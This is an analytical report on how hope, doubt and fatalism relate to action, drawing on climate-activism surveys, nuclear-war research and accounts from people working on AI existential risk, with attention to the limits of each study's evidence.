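In April 2013, researchers asked a national sample of Americans who believed in global warming what, if anything, made them hopeful about reducing it. Of the 435 who answered, 17% said they weren't hopeful, 16% mentioned efforts people were already making, and 15% mentioned growing awareness. When the researchers asked about doubts, 25% said people didn't care enough or wouldn't change, and 18% mentioned greed or money. Only 10% said nature or God was in control, and 6% said it was too late. Most of these doubts reflected pessimism about other people, and few reflected fatalism.

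The researchers turned the answers into a questionnaire, which they gave to a new sample that December. They separated "constructive" hope, the belief that people will solve the problem, from "false" hope, the belief that it will solve itself. They divided doubt in the same way. The table shows how each attitude correlated with two outcomes among 1,310 people.

| Attitude | Example | Willingness to take political action | Support for climate policies |
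|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late | −0.43 | −0.40 |

A correlation of 0.19 is weak, meaning that differences in constructive hope account for less than 4% of the differences in willingness to act. Hope was more strongly linked to willingness to act among people who also doubted that others were doing enough. This fits the idea that people work hardest when they think there could be a bad outcome that they can prevent.

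The large negative figure for fatalistic doubt may partly reflect doubt that humans cause global warming, which would make it weaker evidence that fatalism discourages action. One of the statements was that humans can't affect the climate because nobody can fight Mother Nature. Someone who thinks global warming is natural would agree with that and oppose limits on carbon dioxide without feeling despair. The researchers had excluded only people who were very or extremely sure that warming wasn't happening, so the sample probably included many who doubted that humans were causing it. The survey is therefore weak evidence about people who accept that humans caused the problem and think it is too late to fix. It also measured only what people intended to do if someone they liked and respected asked them.

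The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala made a similar distinction in 2012. According to *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, a summary from NAAEE, an association of environmental educators, she surveyed 723 teenagers and 381 young adults to find out whether young people's hope goes with environmentally friendly behaviour or is merely illusory optimism. Those with more constructive hope reported more environmentally friendly behaviour, even after she allowed for their values and knowledge. Those whose hope came from denying that the problem was serious reported less.

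Expecting a good outcome may matter less than seeing a way to reach it. In *Efficacy and resilience are associated with environmental action*, an exploratory study of students, hope correlated with taking a leading role in environmental action, but optimism did not correlate significantly with environmental action.

Believing that action works isn't enough to make most people join a campaign. *Hope and Fear* reports a survey of more than 430 students in Northern California, of whom 80% agreed that their own actions influence climate change and 86% that collective action will help. Only 25% reported joining a climate protest and 18% an environmental organisation outside college, while 72% reported choosing not to buy a product.

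### Which comes first

Researchers who interviewed people at a climate march found that some had arrived without hope and gained it when they saw how many others had come. Some felt no hope and marched out of duty, while others had been hopeful from the start. A questionnaire at the end of the march would have found many hopeful marchers, including some who were hopeful because of the march. Action can also give hope to people who only watch. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, several participants said that young activists made them hopeful.

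In *From collective restriction to critical action*, DeLuna, Neville and Hoang (2026) surveyed 408 people in the United States, nearly all of them women of colour. They found that hope for the future of one's group was more strongly linked to social action than hope for oneself. In their model, people see that others are restricting their group's freedom, become motivated to change this, grow more hopeful and then act. But the survey measured everything at once, so the same data could also have arisen if people acted first and became hopeful afterwards.

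DeLuna and colleagues also cite a study that followed young people of colour over time. Those with more hope showed larger increases in social action, which is better evidence that hope comes before action. But a supportive family or school might have given them both the hope and the opportunities to act.

A good way to reduce this problem is to compare each person with themselves at an earlier time. *Untangling the components of hope* (2019) did this in a test of a programme that helped people talk about climate change. It divided hope into agency, the sense that one can pursue a goal, and pathways, the ability to think of ways to reach it. People with more agency talked about the climate more often, but when a person's agency rose, they didn't talk about it more often than before. The programme seemed to work by helping people think of more ways to hold a conversation and deal with obstacles.

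Comparing hopeful people with less hopeful ones may exaggerate how much an individual would do if made more hopeful. The programme's participants already wanted to talk about climate change more often, so it might not help someone who has given up.

### A year with young activists

*A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) followed 151 environmental activists and volunteers in Britain and 90 other young people for a year. The table gives the difference between the two groups in points on each scale, with 95% intervals. The later figures adjust for each person's starting score.

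| | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope about the climate | +1.8 (−2.0 to 5.5) | +11.1 (7.1 to 15.1) | +1.9 (−5.4 to 9.2) |
| Distress about the climate | +1.6 (−1.4 to 4.6) | +5.4 (1.4 to 9.4) | −4.2 (−10.2 to 1.8) |
| General wellbeing | +1.9 (0.5 to 3.3) | +5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | +2.2 (0.0 to 4.5) |

After six months, the activists and volunteers were both more hopeful and more distressed about the climate than the comparison group. By the end of the year, neither difference was clear, although their wellbeing was still slightly higher.

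The figures at the start are the most surprising, because people who were already activists or volunteers were hardly more hopeful than everyone else. If activism steadily built hope, or if mainly hopeful people became activists, the survey should have found a larger gap. It could still have missed a difference of up to about five points.

The gap in hope at six months might come from what happened between the first and second surveys. It can't be the effect of becoming an activist, because the activists had joined before the study began. The second survey took place in the summer of the hottest year on record, when some British activists faced long prison sentences. Thompson and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the rise in distress.

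Only 127 of the 241 participants completed the last survey. The researchers gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts in age, income and other characteristics recorded at the start. This weighting can't correct for people who lost hope during the study and stopped responding. The study also relied on the groups participants had placed themselves in at the start and didn't track how much they did afterwards, so it can't show whether hopeful activists kept going longer.

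Average scores for hope and despair also rose together in a study of people living through a war. Marciano, Kimhi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of hope and despair*, surveyed the same 745 Israelis in December 2024 and June 2025. The rise in both averages doesn't prove that individuals felt more of both, since some people could have become more hopeful while others became more despairing. The hope questions were about whether people, their families and others would emerge stronger from the crisis, and the researchers didn't measure action. But the result is a good reason not to treat a high despair score as proof that someone has lost hope.

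### Activists who left

Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* that most studies of climate activists include only people who are still active. They interviewed 18 young Californians who had stayed in a climate organisation and 17 who had left one. They asked the first group what kept them involved and the second what had done so before they left.

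| What they mentioned | Stayed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of reaching the organisation's goals | 44% | 18% |
| A general belief that people can make a difference together | 56% | 59% |
| Doing their part whether or not it would succeed | 50% | 53% |
| Fear or anxiety about the climate as a motive | 33% | 71% |
| Training from other members | 56% | 12% |
| Burnout or overwork as an obstacle | 78% | 53% |

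The difference in hope is in the expected direction, but it comes from eight people in one group and three in the other. If hope were equally common among those who stayed and those who left, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The difference in training is more striking, but among more than 40 reasons, a few large gaps are likely by chance.

Castiglione and colleagues conclude that people who stayed believed more strongly in what their groups could achieve. The counts of reasons for staying give little support to this, since those who stayed and those who left mentioned a general belief in collective action about equally often. When asked about obstacles, however, people who had left described weaker ties to the community and more disagreement with their organisation's strategy. Leaving may have made them remember their old colleagues less fondly.

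Exhaustion alone doesn't seem to explain why people quit, since those who stayed mentioned burnout more often than those who quit. Perhaps they mentioned it more because they were still doing the work. About half of each group said they acted because it was right, whether or not they would succeed. That motive may be why some people continue when they have little hope.

### Fear of nuclear war

In 1987, the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on how Americans reacted to the possibility of nuclear war. The typical American expected a nuclear war to cause complete destruction and didn't expect to survive it. Most also wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. Yet the typical person seldom worried about nuclear war and took no action to prevent it.

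Most people who thought a war was likely did not march against nuclear weapons. In June 1982, about a million people did so in New York, in one of the largest protests in American history. They made up less than half of 1% of the country's population, a far smaller share than had told pollsters that war was likely.

Fiske's review suggests that activists differed from others in their sense of political efficacy, the belief that citizens could influence what governments did about nuclear weapons. Many people who shared the activists' fears did not believe this. Activists also tended to have more concrete images of what a war would do to people. For someone who thinks that only two governments can prevent a war, it makes sense to spend the evening with family instead of at a meeting. People also have more immediate worries, and it is easy to put aside a danger that has lasted for decades without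 leading to war.

These findings fit the theories of fear appeals, but they are correlations. Activism probably increased people's confidence in their own influence, because people learn about politics by organising marches and meeting senators.

In 1992, Robert Schatz and Fiske reviewed surveys from several countries and found that concern about nuclear war rose in the early 1980s and fell later in the decade. People had good reason to be less afraid as relations between the superpowers improved, but tens of thousands of warheads remained. A movement that depends on fear may therefore lose support before it achieves its goals.

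### The Harvard audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a Harvard survey in which the median estimate of the risk from AI rose from 50% to 70% after a talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Soares was also one of the researchers, and he and Kestin later published the survey results together.

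About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event. The median answer rose by one option, from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the 70% figure is the midpoint of that higher range. But 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%.

Before Soares spoke, 93% of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 96% afterwards. In other surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinions may have changed since then, but the audience had also chosen to attend a talk with this title. The 89 respondents may not represent everyone in the room. About 85 of them agreed afterwards, and if everyone else in the room had disagreed, the share agreeing would have been 47%.

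Without a comparison group, the surveys can't show how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. The researchers could have created such a group by asking some people to answer both surveys before the talk.

The survey suggests that people can give a high estimate without becoming resigned. After the event, 65% put the risk at 40% or more and 96% called reducing it a global priority, so at least 61% did both. These respondents may have been pessimistic but still thought action could help.

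### Death with dignity

People who have spent years on AI risk provide evidence about effort that an audience survey can't. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a post announcing the institute's new strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail to control advanced AI, but that people should still try to improve the odds of survival. He measured dignity in log-odds, so any project that doubles the odds of survival earns one unit of dignity.

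Counting dignity this way lets people see progress when success is very unlikely. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising it from 25% to 40%, because both roughly double the odds. The second improvement would save about 150 times as many lives in expectation, but the measure is partly meant to keep people working when their effort does little good.

Yudkowsky joked about doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", so he must have been rounding down a small chance. He also rejected the idea that dignity means accepting death quietly, because quiet acceptance wouldn't improve anyone's odds. In this report's terms, he was an extreme pessimist but not a fatalist.

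He published the post on April Fools' Day and left readers to decide how seriously to take it. His later work suggests he meant most of it. Three years later, he and Soares published a book urging people to stop the development of superhuman AI, so he had probably not given up.

Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, replied that people should play to their outs instead. In card games, an out is a card still to come that would win the game. A poker player has a 4% chance of winning if only two of the 46 cards she hasn't seen would win her the hand. She should make the play that wins if one of them appears, since her choices make no difference otherwise. Ladish thought people would find it easier to work towards a possible victory than towards a more dignified defeat.

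The two approaches lead to much the same work, but each carries a risk. Talk of dignified death may persuade people there is nothing left to do. Looking for outs may encourage them to assume whatever would make their plan succeed, which Yudkowsky warned against. If a plan needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, its chance of success is below 1%, and someone who takes all three for granted may miss a better plan.

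A losing card player can also gamble freely because she has nothing left to lose. A desperate act against AI could ruin other people's chances of success, and Yudkowsky told readers not to abandon ordinary ethics even if they expected to lose. Neither writer offered evidence about which idea makes people work harder.

### Working without comfort

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares expecting doom to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone has the illness. The writer refuses to cheer himself up with "there's a chance" because he thinks wishful thinking put humanity in danger. Even so, he suggests a 3% or 5% chance that things will go well, and keeps working to create "space for miracles". He still has hope on the standard account, since he wants humanity to survive and thinks it possible.

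He also finds uncertainty so unpleasant that he feels tempted to raise his estimate of doom to escape it. He says that people who expect the worst suffer less from bad news, and he thinks depression makes every prediction gloomier. If he is right, despair and a high p(doom) could be correlated partly because despair raises the estimate.

His account gives some support to the idea that poor prospects reduce effort. He keeps trying, but thinks it makes sense to work harder when there is a clear way to make progress and to spend more time on hobbies and family when there isn't. This is close to the policy implied by the decision model in log-odds.

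Another writer claims to have gone further and worked calmly against doom while believing nothing he did would matter. He compares this to video games in which players try hard to survive as long as possible, even though they always lose. If people can do this for years, fatalism need not stop them from working. But he was describing how he felt that day and admits it might be a fluke. He also notes that players can see their progress, which people trying to prevent an AI disaster often can't.

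Other accounts describe more distress. A campaigner for a pause in AI development says he had known about the danger for years before it felt real. He then cried every few days for about two months, and he still has to ignore the subject at times to function. A psychotherapist who also works on AI risk told the campaigner that he finds the work fun. The therapist noticed that he thought about the risk less while he was too ill to work for a couple of months. Worry leads people to work on a danger, but the work may also keep them worried.

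### Why the accounts leave out people who gave up

These accounts show that some people keep working when they expect to fail, but they can't show how common this is. Suppose 100 people become convinced that AI will probably destroy humanity, and within a year 80 of them stop working on the problem. If 10 of the 20 who continue write about it, but only two of the 80 who stopped do, then 10 of the 12 accounts will describe perseverance, even though most of the people gave up.

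People who quit have less reason to write. They may no longer read the forums where these posts appear, or may feel ashamed of leaving work they still think is important. Those who continue want to encourage their colleagues, and perhaps themselves. But some people presumably leave for other reasons, such as money, family or a lower estimate of the risk, so it would also be a mistake to assume that everyone who left did so out of despair.

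The accounts may also exaggerate how distressed the remaining workers are, because people who aren't distressed have little reason to write guides to confronting doom. The campaigner suspects that the field attracts people who can think about terrible outcomes without feeling them. Such people might keep working after a gloomy forecast that would discourage almost anyone else.

Thompson and colleagues held group discussions that included young people who weren't environmental activists. One participant, whom a study of committed activists would have left out, described giving up. This person had wanted to do much more for the environment "when I still felt, like, there was hope", but had since read more bad news and come to feel a sense of doom.
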